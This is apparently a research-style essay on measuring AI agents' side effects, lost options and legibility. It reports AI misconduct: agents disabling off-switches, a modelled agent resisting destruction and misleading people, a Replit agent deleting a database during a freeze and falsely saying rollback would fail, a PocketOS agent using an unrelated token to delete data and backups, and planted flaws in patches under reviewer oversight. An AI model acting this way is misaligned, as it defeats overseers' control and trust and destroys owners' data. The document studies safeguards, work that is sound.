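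High empowerment isn't always a good sign. Turner and colleagues mention a proposal to limit an agent's side effects by minimising its empowerment, on the theory that an agent with more control tends to have larger effects.

### Ten later requests

Suppose the marquee firm's agent tidies the records at the end of the season. Ten requests might come later, such as reissuing an invoice or finding a customer's floor plan. Each request has a starting value of 1, which is multiplied by 0.9 for every hour the request takes, and each takes an hour. If the agent leaves the records untouched, the ten requests are worth 10 × 0.9 = 9.0.

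Archiving old records makes two of the requests take three hours each, so the total becomes 8 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.9³ = 8.66. Deleting the records makes those two requests impossible and leaves a total of 8 × 0.9 = 7.2. The agent could also move everything behind a password that only it has. It could still complete all ten requests, but the owner could complete only four, so her total would fall to 4 × 0.9 = 3.6.

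The table gives each measure from the agent's point of view, as in the 2018, 2019 and 2020 papers. For simplicity, it counts only the ten completed requests as outcomes, uses one stand-in goal per request, and ignores the time spent tidying.

| Measure | Untouched | Two archived | Two deleted | Owner locked out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability, γ = 0.9 (loss) | 0 | 0.034 | 0.18 | 0 |
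| Relative reachability, γ = 1 (loss) | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Attainable utility, PENALTY / SCALE | 0 | 0.038 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Future tasks, average value | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| Empowerment within one hour (bits) | 3.32 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.32 |
| Empowerment within three hours (bits) | 3.32 | 3.32 | 3.00 | 3.32 |

All the measures detect the deletion but miss the lockout, and they differ on the archive. The discounted measures show a small loss for the archive, which seems right because the owner can still get the records by waiting. Without a discount, relative reachability treats a slow option as equal to a fast one. Under empowerment, archiving looks as bad as deletion with a one-hour limit and harmless with a three-hour limit. Turner and colleagues also object that empowerment depends on how the designer encodes actions.

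Empowerment can also stay the same when an agent exchanges one option for another. If the agent deletes two records but sets up two new kinds of report, it still has ten outcomes to choose from, so its empowerment is still 3.32 bits. Krakovna and colleagues make this point in both papers with the example of a restaurant's conveyor belt, where an agent could replace a dish of sushi with a vase without changing its empowerment. Relative reachability would still count the loss of the sushi.

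The password could also let the agent complete each request immediately, without the owner's approval, raising its total to 10.0. Relative reachability would stay at 0 because it ignores gains, but the attainable utility ratio would rise to 1.0 / 9.0 = 0.11. Turner and colleagues count gains because an agent that would otherwise be shut down can do more if it disables its off-switch, and a measure that counts only losses would not penalise this. In their tests, agents whose penalty ignored gains disabled the switch, while agents using the full method with a model of the environment did not. However, Krakovna and colleagues observed that penalising every change also discourages improvements. For example, an agent would be penalised for setting up online payments for the firm.

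These figures treat the ten requests as equally important. If one request needs a deleted record for the tax return, the owner might give that request half of the total weight and split the rest equally among the other nine. Losing it would then count as a loss of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and losing any other would count as a loss of 0.05. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning such weights from human feedback. How the requests are divided also matters, because splitting "reissue an invoice" into twenty separate requests would make invoices dominate an unweighted average.

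Discounting for time also doesn't account for financial cost. If a specialist could restore the deleted records within an hour for £2,000, relative reachability would show a loss of only 0.018 instead of 0.18, because it would include the extra hour but not the £2,000 cost. A tester should therefore treat any outcome that costs more than the stated limit to restore as unreachable.

### Choosing the baseline

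The size of a loss depends on the comparison case. One candidate is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began, but comparing against it can count changes made by other people as losses. In their paper on relative reachability, Krakovna and colleagues tested this with a simulated restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. The agent could reach its goal just as quickly without touching the dish. But when they scored relative reachability or attainable utility against the starting state, the agent took the dish off the belt, because the customer's meal would have counted as a loss. They call this interference. The marquee firm's agent would also be interfering if it locked the office manager out of a folder to stop her deleting expired quotes.

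The inaction baseline compares the current state with the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing since the start. This removes the reason to interfere, since the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, but it can lead the agent to undo good work. In another test, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a moving belt before the vase reaches the end and breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so it counts as a deviation from the baseline for as long as it stays intact. The agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, which is called offsetting. A booking agent could similarly persuade a customer to renew a lapsing reservation, take credit for the renewal, and then cancel the reservation because it would otherwise have lapsed.

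The stepwise inaction baseline is a world in which the agent skipped only its latest action. With this baseline, rescuing the vase counts once, when it happens, and putting the vase back brings no benefit. Turner and colleagues introduced the baseline, and Krakovna and colleagues adopted a variant in a later revision of their 2018 paper. Turner and colleagues' full method behaved well in all five of their small test environments. The version with a starting-state baseline interfered with a moving pallet, and the version with an inaction baseline put the rescued vase back. Relative reachability failed two of the tests. Turner and colleagues attribute this to its baseline and its neglect of gains, and they expect it to pass all five if it adopts their choices on both.

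The stepwise baseline can miss delayed harm. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact when the tester scores that action. By the time the vase breaks, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing more. The usual remedy is to compare the predicted outcome of taking each action and then staying idle with the predicted outcome of staying idle throughout.

The remedy can make the penalty much larger. Suppose a stand-in goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays switched on, and the agent will be shut down in two steps unless it disables the switch. Comparing only the next step gives a penalty of 1 for disabling the switch, because an agent that waited could still disable it one step later. Comparing with the coming shutdown gives a penalty of 1 / (1 − γ), which is 250 at the discount of 0.996 used in the experiments.

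Even this remedy has a gap, which Krakovna and colleagues illustrated in 2020. In their example, an agent has to open the door to go to a shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes it. Once the agent is outside, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty. Comparing the result with inaction from the start, where the vase stays intact, gives the agent a reason to close the door.

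Closing the door and putting the vase back on the belt both undo the agent's own action, but only the first is desirable. Krakovna and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the undone effect was part of the task. They recommend comparing the agent's behavior with doing nothing from the start, and designing the task reward to protect the intended result, for example by rewarding the agent for as long as the vase is intact instead of once for removing it from the belt. This seems the best choice for a tester who scores finished runs, because the tester can compare the whole run with inaction and check at the end that the rescued booking is still in the calendar.

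Doing nothing isn't always a sensible default, however. An agent driving a car on a winding road would crash if it did nothing, so spilling coffee in the car would not count as a loss under the stepwise baseline. Similarly, if a firm depends on its agent and the agent stopped answering enquiries for a year, most of the customers would leave, so a lot of carelessness would look harmless by comparison. A better default might be to honour existing bookings and pass everything else to the owner, but someone has to write that default for each setting.

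Chance causes a further difficulty. Suppose that someone who enters a room knocks over a vase 10 per cent of the time. The agent shouldn't interfere in those cases, but it also shouldn't break the vase itself in the other 90 per cent. Comparing its run with an average over both possibilities wouldn't distinguish the two cases. Krakovna and colleagues therefore suggest comparing runs that have the same random events, which is possible in a simulator but hard elsewhere.

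### Whose options count

The lockout scored zero because every formula in the table measured the agent's own abilities. A tester could repeat the calculations using the actions available to the owner instead. If the owner could otherwise complete the ten requests as quickly as the agent, relative reachability would show a loss of 6 × 0.9 / 10 = 0.54, three times the loss from deletion. This version is only a proposal, but because the owner loses an option when the agent disables the off switch, it would also solve the off-switch problem without penalising improvements.

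Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, build a measure around people from the start. For each goal g that a person might have, C(g, s) is 1 if the goal is already met in state s, and otherwise it is the probability of reaching it, discounted for delay. Individual power is

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(g, s)^ζ,

where ζ is greater than 1 and gives extra weight to reliable options. Heitzig and Potham favour ζ = 2. A date that the owner can certainly have then adds 1 to the sum, while two dates that she has a 50 per cent chance of getting add only 0.25 each. In the ten-request example, with γ = 0.9, her power is 3.02 bits if the agent leaves the records untouched, 2.92 after archiving, 2.70 after deletion and 1.70 after the lockout. The ranking matches the loss in her total value.

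Empowerment is based on distinguishable results, whether or not anyone might want them, while Heitzig and Potham's measure uses the chance of achieving possible goals and allows for human mistakes. If the owner's chance of picking the option she wants from a menu of k options is e² / (e² + k − 1), she succeeds 60 per cent of the time with six options and 28 per cent with 20. Ignoring delay, her power under their measure falls from 1.09 to 0.65 bits when the menu grows from six options to 20. An empowerment calculation that assumes perfect choices would rise from 2.58 to 4.32 bits.

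The same allowance for mistakes can give an agent a reason to ask for confirmation. In one of Heitzig and Potham's models, a person gives or confirms the wrong order 10 per cent of the time, and each step of delay reduces the value by 1 per cent. If the orders conflict, the process starts again. The value is 0.89 if the agent acts on the first order, 0.96 if it asks for one confirmation, and slightly less than 0.96 if it asks for two. An agent that maximised empowerment would not ask, because empowerment does not account for mistakes.

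Heitzig and Potham also combine the power of several people:

P(s) = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × I(s)),

where the sum covers each person's individual power and ξ sets how strongly the total favours those with the least. Take ξ = 1 and suppose that the owner and a customer each have 3 bits, which gives P = 2. If a strict no-refund policy raises the owner to 5 bits and lowers the customer to 1, their bits still add up to 6, but P falls to 0.91.

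With ξ = 1, if two people have 1 bit each, no gain for one can make up for the other losing that bit. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that this much inequality aversion may seem extreme. The choice of ξ is a moral judgment, so it seems best to report each person's loss before combining the losses into one number.

The paper contains proofs and simple models, not experiments. It also predicts that an agent can protect human power and still resist human control. In one model, the agent usually allows a person to pause it but disables the button that would destroy it, because destruction would permanently remove the help it provides. The agent might also mislead people about how others will behave if the false belief helped them reach more goals. A tester should therefore list the owner's ability to stop or replace the agent as a separate option, so that gains in other options can't hide the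 loss of this one.

The calculation also relies on a model of how people behave and a list of what they might want. If the model assumes that the owner can find archived records when she can't, the calculation will count options she doesn't have. Heitzig and Potham warn that errors like this could lead to wishful thinking, and they call for independent testing.

### Losses that the task requires

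Useful work closes some options. Every booking, for example, commits a marquee to a date. Krakovna and colleagues contrast an agent that breaks a vase by taking a short cut with one that breaks eggs to make an omelette. Only breaking the vase was avoidable, but both actions are irreversible, so a ban on irreversible actions would also rule out making the omelette.

The natural reply is to count only losses beyond what the task requires:

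excess loss = loss from the agent's run − smallest loss from any acceptable way to complete the task.

Suppose a customer wants a marquee for 30 guests on 14 June, and ten other customers might make requests for that day. Reserving a small marquee would rule out one of those requests, for a loss of 0.9 / 10 = 0.09. The agent instead reserves the largest marquee, which rules out three requests, for a loss of 0.27 and an excess loss of 0.27 − 0.09 = 0.18.

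None of the four formulas includes this subtraction. In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues approach the same result by setting the weight β to the highest value at which the agent still completes its task. Their experiments support distinguishing larger losses from smaller ones. In one grid, the agent has to push a box to reach its goal, and it can't restore the starting state whichever way it pushes. An agent rewarded only for reversibility lost that reward either way, and it pushed the box into a corner, as an agent without the reward did. The future-task agent pushed the box aside, where it could still be moved.

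The method was less reliable when a neural network had to estimate the values. In a puzzle with three boxes, the network-based agent caused an average of 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 3 for an agent with no extra reward. This is a clear improvement, but the agent still usually caused damage it could have avoided.

Excess loss is harder to define for the marquee firm than for a box in a grid, because it depends on how the owner words the task. If she asks the agent to reduce storage costs, a monthly contract with a smaller discount would be enough, so the twelve-month commitment counts as excess. If she asks for the lowest possible price, only the twelve-month contract will do, so the excess loss is zero, even though she is just as unable to move to the other yard. The tester also has to decide how much extra time or money an acceptable alternative may take, since going round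 the vase takes longer than walking through it. Nobody can check every alternative, so the tester has to use the smallest loss anyone has found.

Reports should therefore give excess loss alongside total loss and the price of the best alternative. If the owner could have kept her freedom to move for another £100, the agent made a poor choice, whatever her exact words were. If it would have cost £10,000, the contract may have been reasonable. An agent that does nothing would have no loss of either kind, so readers also need the task result to interpret the scores.

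Sometimes the whole task is to close an option. If a customer asks the firm to erase her records, an agent that secretly keeps a copy has a lower total loss of options than one that deletes everything, but it has failed to do what she asked. Complete deletion is the only acceptable way to finish this task, so the agent that deletes everything has an excess loss of zero.

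## Testing what options a working agent leaves

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) points out that relative reachability needs a value for every pair of states, so the number of values to estimate grows with the square of the number of states. A folder of 30 files, each either present or deleted, has 2³⁰ (about a billion) possible states and therefore about 10¹⁸ pairs.

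Attainable utility and empowerment have a related problem. Both depend on what would happen if the agent behaved differently, and a tester can learn that only by trying many actions from the same state. The marquee firm's software never stays in one state for long, because customers keep writing in and the contractor's calendar keeps filling up. Practical tests therefore cover a sample of outcomes that people might want, rather than every state.

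### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) was an early attempt to measure side effects in a world with too many states to enumerate. Its game board follows Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell lives or dies according to how many of its eight neighbours are alive. The agent earns points for building patterns in some places or clearing them from others. There are also fragile green patterns nearby, and damaging them does not affect the agent's score.

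To score the damage, the testers run a copy of the level for the same number of steps without the agent, then compare the green cells on the two boards. The score is the smallest total penalty for turning one board into the other. The penalty is tanh(n/5) for moving a cell n squares (0.20 for one square, 0.96 for ten) and 1 for adding or removing a cell. Because some levels contain random growth, the testers average 1,000 successive boards from each run before comparing them.

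Agents trained only to earn points caused 30 to 50 per cent less damage as they learned to focus on their goals, but further gains in skill did not make them safer. Turner and colleagues then added the attainable-utility penalty, using a single stand-in goal generated by a neural network from random exploration. In levels with random growth, the penalised agent caused 61 per cent less damage and earned 11 per cent more reward than an agent without the penalty. In levels where the agent had to clear patterns, the penalty reduced damage by only about a quarter. The main comparison tested agents on the levels they had trained on, but penalised agents also caused less damage in a smaller experiment that used a new level in every episode.

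The agent needed a million practice steps just to learn the value of its stand-in goal, and a firm could not allow such practice on live records. SafeLife's score also measures how much the board has changed, not what anyone can still do with it. At the marquee firm, a similar score would penalise an agent more for moving a thousand old invoices to a tidier folder than for deleting the one invoice the tax office wants.

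### The follow-on test

A more direct measure is to have someone try to use what the agent leaves behind. In a proposed follow-on test, the tester copies the state after the agent finishes and asks a collaborator to meet a set of later requests, starting from that copy. The collaborator also attempts the same requests starting from a comparison copy that the agent never touched. Each request has a time limit and a spending limit.

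Suppose the marquee firm's agent moves all the bookings to a new calendar service. The tester gives the office manager 20 requests, each with a limit of 30 minutes and £20. Each request starts from a fresh copy, so one can't affect the next.

| Where the office manager could meet the request | Number of requests |
|---|---|
| Both copies | 14 |
| Only the comparison copy | 3 |
| Only the agent's copy | 2 |
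| Neither copy | 1 |

Without the agent's changes she could have met 17 requests. She can still meet 14 of those, so the share of options kept is 14 / 17, or 82 per cent. Comparing the totals, 17 without the changes and 16 with them, would understate the loss, because two of the 16 are new. The tester should also report how long the 14 remaining requests take. If they took six minutes each on average before the move and 15 minutes after it, the agent has made those options slower to use.

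The office manager has to use her own login, because a test with the agent's permissions would not reveal that the agent had locked her out. The agent must not see the requests in advance, or it could preserve only the ability to fulfil those requests. A firm could start from a copy of last March's records and use the requests that customers and staff made in April and May. Common requests would appear about as often as they do in practice, but the tester would have to add rare, important ones, such as a tax inspection, by hand.

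When the collaborator is a language model, some failures will be random. If the model has a 0.9 probability of meeting each of 20 requests from either copy, an average of about two requests (20 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 1.8) will look lost even though nothing has changed. Running each request five times, and counting it as available if at least three attempts succeed, would cut the expected number of false losses to about 0.2.

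Existing benchmarks contain parts of this design. In Recovery-Bench, one agent takes over another's failed attempt, but its goal is to finish the same task. EvoArena's software chains rerun tests of existing features after each change. These tests check a fixed list of later uses and don't involve a collaborator.

The main difficulty is that a tester can copy files but not the people the agent deals with. If the agent signs a twelve-month storage contract, a copy of the firm's computer includes the contract but not the yard owner who will enforce it. The tester has to simulate a yard owner who insists on payment, and the result depends on how realistic the simulation is.

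### The undo test

An undo test, also a proposed design, measures how much of the starting state a collaborator can restore. The tester saves that state for grading but hides it from the collaborator, who gets a fixed budget and only the backups and tools the firm would really have. The tester then records the share of items restored, the cost, and anything the restoration destroyed.

Suppose the agent deletes 200 customer records on Monday night, and the firm takes 30 bookings before anyone notices on Thursday. Restoring Monday's backup takes ten minutes and brings back all 200 records, but it erases the 30 bookings. Copying only the customer records out of the backup takes three hours and keeps the bookings. A score based on records recovered and time taken would favour the first repair, even though the owner probably wants the second.

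The undo test can reveal losses that the follow-on requests don't cover. But it also counts harmless losses, such as duplicate photographs nobody will need, and it can miss temporary ones. If the delivery addresses disappear on Saturday morning and come back that night, everything has been restored, but the marquees are a day late. The follow-on test therefore seems the better main measure of option preservation, with the undo test as a check for losses its requests missed.

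### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, a Replit coding agent deleted a live database while Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out the agent. Fortune (2025) reports that the deletion happened during a freeze on changes and affected data on more than 1,200 executives and more than 1,190 companies.

The agent told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. In posts that LatestLY reproduces, he wrote that Replit had also claimed to have destroyed every version of the database, but that the rollback worked. Fortune reports that he recovered the data manually, so the accounts differ on the method, but both contradict the agent. Replit's quick-start guide, which The Stack quotes, listed database changes among those a rollback reverses. Fortune does not report how many records he recovered, so it is unclear whether he got everything back.

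The agent was wrong about the effects of its own actions, so a tester should attempt a recovery before accepting an agent's account of what is recoverable. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he would have treated a recoverable loss as permanent. The opposite error could be worse, because an owner who wrongly believes a backup exists may allow a deletion she would otherwise have stopped.

People can also misjudge whether a loss is permanent. In April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database and volume-level backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. According to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), the hosting company, Railway, first indicated that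 it could not recover the data but later restored it, apparently in full. Mahmoud Abdelwahab explained on Railway's blog that a deletion through its programming interface had taken effect immediately, with no way to undo it, while a deletion through the dashboard could be undone for 48 hours. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to all deletions.

Whether PocketOS lost the option of restoring its database depends on the limits set on time and outside help. Its founder could not have restored the database alone within an hour, but did get it back with Railway's help. An undo test with a one-hour limit would record a total loss, while one that allowed a week and outside help would record a full recovery after a long outage.

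### Grading actions before they happen

An undo test finds a loss only after the agent has acted. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter that estimates in advance whether someone could reverse an action. A person writes a rule for each tool that changes something, and the rule determines the action's reversibility score. In the table, w is the writer's confidence in the rule, between 0 and 1.

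| What the rule records | Airline example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Another action reverses it exactly | None | w |
| The agent can reverse it while a stated condition holds | Changing the bags on a reservation | w if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| Another action compensates for it at a loss | Changing flights and paying the fare difference | w × (1 − loss) |
| It permanently uses something up | Spending a single-use certificate | 0 |
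| It has an effect outside the system | Emailing a certificate | 0 |

The filter searches for a series of steps that would reverse the agent's plan, scores the series by its weakest step, and blocks the plan if the score is below 0.80. With w = 0.95, a flight change scores 0.855 and passes if the loss is 0.10, but scores 0.76 and is blocked if the loss is 0.20. Adding an emailed certificate to either plan reduces the score to 0.

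Kang and colleagues tested the filter with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. They attempted 150 runs for each combination of model and company, with and without the filter. With the filter, the mean task score rose in eight of the 18 combinations. For the airline, it rose by 0.11 to 0.18 for the four weaker models and fell by 0.07 and 0.12 for the two stronger ones. When they matched runs of the same task, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the change in score was entirely above zero in four combinations and entirely below zero in four others.

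The filter did worst in the shop, where it lowered gpt-oss-120B's score from 0.455 to 0.213. It often blocked returns and exchanges because of their effects outside the system. Returning a parcel is hard to reverse, but the customer may have asked for it.

Even the airline gains may have little to do with reversibility. The weaker models may have done better simply because they made fewer changes. In a separate experiment with one model, a version of the filter that blocked nearly every change raised the score by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. Kang and colleagues also caution that task scores don't measure whether the blocked actions would have caused harm.

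The filter never carries out the reversing steps, so its score reflects what the rule's writer believes. The simulated databases would make an undo test fairly easy. A tester could run each action on a copy of the database, run the proposed reversal, and compare the result with the original.

### Reviewers' scores in place of learned values

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the form of the attainable-utility penalty but replace its learned values with scores from any source, such as a smaller language model or a fixed safety rule. The penalty Δ(s, a) adds up how far each reviewer's score for action a in state s differs from the same reviewer's score for a cautious default action. The system takes the action with the highest value of U(s, a) − λΔ(s, a), where U is the agent's own rating of the action. It then adjusts λ, the weight of the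 penalty:

new λ = λ + η(ℓ − α).

Here ℓ is the loss from the action, α is the loss rate the operator will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With η = 0.3, α = 0.05 and a loss of 1 per violation, each violation raises λ by 0.285 and each safe action lowers it by 0.015, so 19 safe actions offset one violation. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run loss rate will not exceed α if the default is always safe and the reviewers' scores always distinguish it from other actions.

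The test used 300 software repair problems from the benchmark SWE-bench Lite. A Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three patches for each problem, with different limits on its effort. In about half the cases, the testers secretly told it to put a security flaw in the most thorough patch. The weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed and scored each patch ten times, with access to four random files from the project each time.

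| Selection method | Selected patches with a planted flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the least thorough patch | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Reviewers, 5% target | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Reviewers, 10% target | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Always the most thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The close match to the targets is weaker evidence than it seems that the reviewers judge patches well, because adjusting λ would push the rate towards the target even if their scores carried little information. If someone picked the most thorough patch for a random 9.1 per cent of the problems and the least thorough for the rest, on average 5 per cent of the selected patches would contain a flaw and 13.5 per cent of the problems would be solved. The reviewers' judgment therefore accounts for only two or three extra solved problems out of 300.

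They may have contributed more on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text games with ethical choices. In one game, a 15 per cent target reduced the violation rate from 21.5 to 12.7 per cent while barely changing the average reward (55.5 against 54.0). Always choosing the least harmful action earned only 35.0. However, a language model judged the violations, and rewards varied considerably between runs.

The method also requires knowing whether each action caused a loss. The testers knew because they had planted the flaws, but a firm might not discover a flaw for months. Both experiments measured violations, not the options that remained. A tester could adapt the method by asking each reviewer how many follow-on requests the owner could still meet after an action, then running follow-on tests to determine the actual losses.

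### The agent's own empowerment

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, estimate a version of empowerment from records of an agent's behaviour, which avoids listing every state. Their measure, effective empowerment, is the average of

log₂ [P(later state | present state, action) / P(later state | present state)]

over the actions the agent takes and the states that follow. An agent that chooses with equal probability among four web pages, each leading to a different later state, has 2 bits. An agent that always opens the same page has 0 bits, even though the other three pages are still available. The standard definition would give both agents 2 bits, because it uses the best possible way of choosing.

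To make the estimate, Song and colleagues convert text into lists of numbers, so that two descriptions of the same state have similar values. They train neural networks to score likely later states, once from the present state alone and once from the state and the action. The estimate is the difference between the two scores. In a small grid world and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where the value can be calculated directly, the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with the calculated values.

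Song and colleagues also ran four models on WebArena, a benchmark of realistic websites. In three of its four domains, effective empowerment had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.94 with average reward, which was higher when a model succeeded faster. The shopping domain showed no clear relationship, and the correlation across all four domains was only 0.39. On τ-bench the overall correlation was 0.71, but in the retail tasks the smaller models scored higher on empowerment because they made varied invalid requests and received varied error messages. On WebArena's Reddit tasks, one model's empowerment score was too high because it left for outside websites in 40 per cent of its runs. Effective empowerment is thus a reasonable guide to ability in some settings, but an agent can also score well by producing many different irrelevant effects.

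In another experiment, the agent had to find a username and password before it could manage an online shop. Typing valid login details had an average estimated empowerment of 0.268 bits, while typing invalid ones had −0.094. (The estimate can be negative, although true empowerment can't.) The method therefore detected when the agent gained control, even though no one had listed logins as important.

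But a gain for the agent does not show whether the owner has kept her options. If the agent changed the password, a score based on the agent's actions would not show her loss, as with the locked records in the ten-request example. Applying the same method to her actions would not fully solve the problem, because she may never have switched the agent off, and losing that option would then barely affect an estimate based on her past behaviour.

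The estimates could still help a tester decide when to run a follow-on test. For example, the tester could copy the system before and after any action with an unusually high score.

### Small commitments that add up

An agent can also remove options gradually, through steps that look harmless one at a time. Suppose the marquee firm's agent sets up an online booking form, then a payment service that reads the form, then reminders that depend on the payment records, and finally a feed to the accountant's agent. On the day each one starts, the office manager could remove it for about £30 of her time. Six months later, 200 live bookings depend on all four, and replacing them would cost £900. The accumulated cost is

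cost of undoing everything together − total cost of undoing each step at the time,

or 900 − 4 × 30 = £780. This figure can be negative, because closing one account might cancel ten commitments at once.

Scores for single actions miss losses that build up over many actions. POLAR's score depends only on the weakest step, so a plan with one step at 0.81 and a plan with twelve such steps both pass. Kang and colleagues add up losses across steps, but only to choose between reversal plans that have already passed. The filter also checks each new plan separately, without adding up losses over the year.

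To measure how losses accumulate, a tester could repeat the follow-on and undo tests after 1, 5, 20 and 80 consecutive tasks. Each result should be compared with a copy that has run without the agent from the start, because a new copy made before each task would already include the agent's earlier commitments. If the share of options kept fell from 98 to 70 per cent over 80 tasks, the owner would see a loss that no single task had revealed.

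Permissions can accumulate in the same way. An owner can easily revoke a permission but may not be able to undo what an agent did with it. In the PocketOS case, the agent found a token (a stored code that grants access) in a file unrelated to its task and used it. The founder, quoted by The Daily WTF, wrote that the company had created the token only to add and remove web domains and did not know it could also delete stored data. The owner's list would have described this token as one for managing domains, so a tester should use a copy of the system to try every login and token the agent can reach.

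## Measuring whether a reader can understand an agent

In a follow-on test, the office manager might fail to reissue an invoice because the agent deleted it or moved it to a folder she would never think to open. In the second case, the invoice still exists but she can't work out what the agent did with it, so the tester needs a measure of legibility to explain the failure.

A reader may want to understand what an agent is trying to do, why, and what it has done. The agent's actions are evidence of its aims, its written reasoning should explain them, and its records, including logs, notes and finished work, are evidence of what it did. Each kind of understanding needs its own test, because the marquee firm's agent could log every booking accurately without giving a usable reason for any of them, or explain a plan clearly and then fail to record a change to it.

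Because legibility depends on the reader, a tester should also report who the readers were, what they already knew, what they could see and how long they had. An owner who knows about the contractor's 72-hour rule will see at once why the agent is ordering Saturday's van on a Wednesday, while a temporary assistant might think the order is a mistake.

### Inferring a goal from actions

Someone working beside a robot arm needs to know which object it is reaching for before it gets there. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, measured this with a model of a watcher who expects the robot to move efficiently. For each possible goal G, the watcher considers how far out of its way the robot has gone if it is heading there:

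detour(G) = cost of the path so far + lowest cost from here to G − lowest cost from the start to G.

The longer the detour, the less likely the goal:

P(G | path so far) = P(G) × e^(−detour(G)) / Z.

P(G) is the probability the watcher gave G before the robot moved. Z is the sum of P(G) × e^(−detour(G)) over all the goals, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the robot is reaching for the left of two cups, and the watcher initially considers both equally likely to be the target. If the arm moves straight towards the left cup, its first few centimetres might be a detour of 0 for that cup and 0.2 for the other, which gives the left cup a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−0.2)) = 0.55. If the arm swings out to the left, the detours might be 0.3 and 2.3, which raises the probability to 0.88.

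The legibility score is the watcher's probability for the true goal, averaged over time:

legibility = Σ w(t) × P(true goal | path up to t) / Σ w(t).

The weight w(t) falls steadily during the movement, because a correct guess is more useful when it comes early.

A tester could adapt this score to software by showing a reader an agent's actions one at a time and asking after each action how likely each possible goal is. Suppose agents H and K both move a customer's booking to a new date. The reader knows only that the agent's goal might be to confirm, move, cancel or refund a booking.

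| Weight | Agent H | Reader's probability for "moving" | Agent K | Reader's probability for "moving" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Opens the customer's request | 0.5 | Checks the stock calendar | 0.25 |
| 3 | Checks the stock calendar | 0.7 | Checks the van calendar | 0.4 |
| 2 | Checks the van calendar | 0.9 | Opens the customer's request | 0.9 |
| 1 | Changes the date | 1.0 | Changes the date | 1.0 |

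H scores (4 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.7 + 2 × 0.9 + 1 × 1.0) / 10 = 0.69, and K scores (4 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.9 + 1 × 1.0) / 10 = 0.50. The difference comes entirely from the first two steps. Both agents take the same four actions and leave the same result, so an episode score could not distinguish them.

A reader who learned nothing and kept guessing among the four goals would score 0.25, but would score 0.5 if there were only two, so the tester has to report the number of possible goals. Steadily falling weights may also be wrong for an office. If K emailed the customer about the new date right after checking the vans, the owner's last chance to stop the email would come when her probability was 0.4, and that figure would matter more than the average.

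Testers also shouldn't pay readers according to this score, because it rewards overconfidence. Suppose a reader thinks one goal has a 70 per cent chance and another has 30 per cent. The reader would score 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average by reporting those figures, but 0.7 by claiming to be certain of the likelier goal. A scoring rule based on squared errors would remove this incentive.

### Legible and predictable actions

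Predictability involves the opposite inference, from goal to action. The watcher already knows the goal, and an action is predictable if it matches what the watcher expects. In the model used by Dragan and colleagues, the most predictable path is the most efficient one, so the straight reach for the left cup is more predictable than the swing, even though the swing reveals the goal sooner. Their experiments with people supported the claim that legibility and predictability can conflict.

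An owner who asked Agent K to move the booking, and who knows that K always starts with the stock calendar, could predict its first step perfectly. An accountant who saw the same step would not know what K was doing. Predictability therefore matters most to the person who assigned the task, while legibility matters most to everyone else who has to work around the agent.

An agent can also overdo its signals. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) had a robot depart from the expected path to make its intent clearer. This helped people understand the robot up to a limit, beyond which the motion confused them and made them less confident that they knew its intent. A software agent that posted a message before every click might have a similar effect, though that would need its own test.

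These early methods assumed a watcher who could see everything. *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization*, by Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa, dropped this assumption because a person sees a movement from one position, which affects how it looks. For a software agent, the equivalent of position is access to information. The accountant's agent sees invoices but not the stock calendar, so a replay that shows both would overstate how well that agent can follow the work.

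### Readable reasoning and complete reasoning

Many models write out a chain of thought, which is text that works towards an answer before giving it. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, grade this text from 0 to 4 on two separate scales, legibility and coverage. Legibility here means only whether a person can follow the text, which is narrower than the meaning used so far. Coverage means whether the text contains all the reasoning the person would need to reach the same answer. The grading instructions include examples in which the model has to find the longest side of a right-angled triangle with shorter sides of 3 and 4.

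| Chain of thought | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Names Pythagoras' theorem and works through the arithmetic | 4 | 4 |
| Gives the same reasoning in German after a question in English | 0 | 4 |
| Shows all the arithmetic without naming the theorem | 4 | 3 |
| States only that it must work out the square root of 25 | 4 | 2 |
| Consists of random letters | 0 | 0 |

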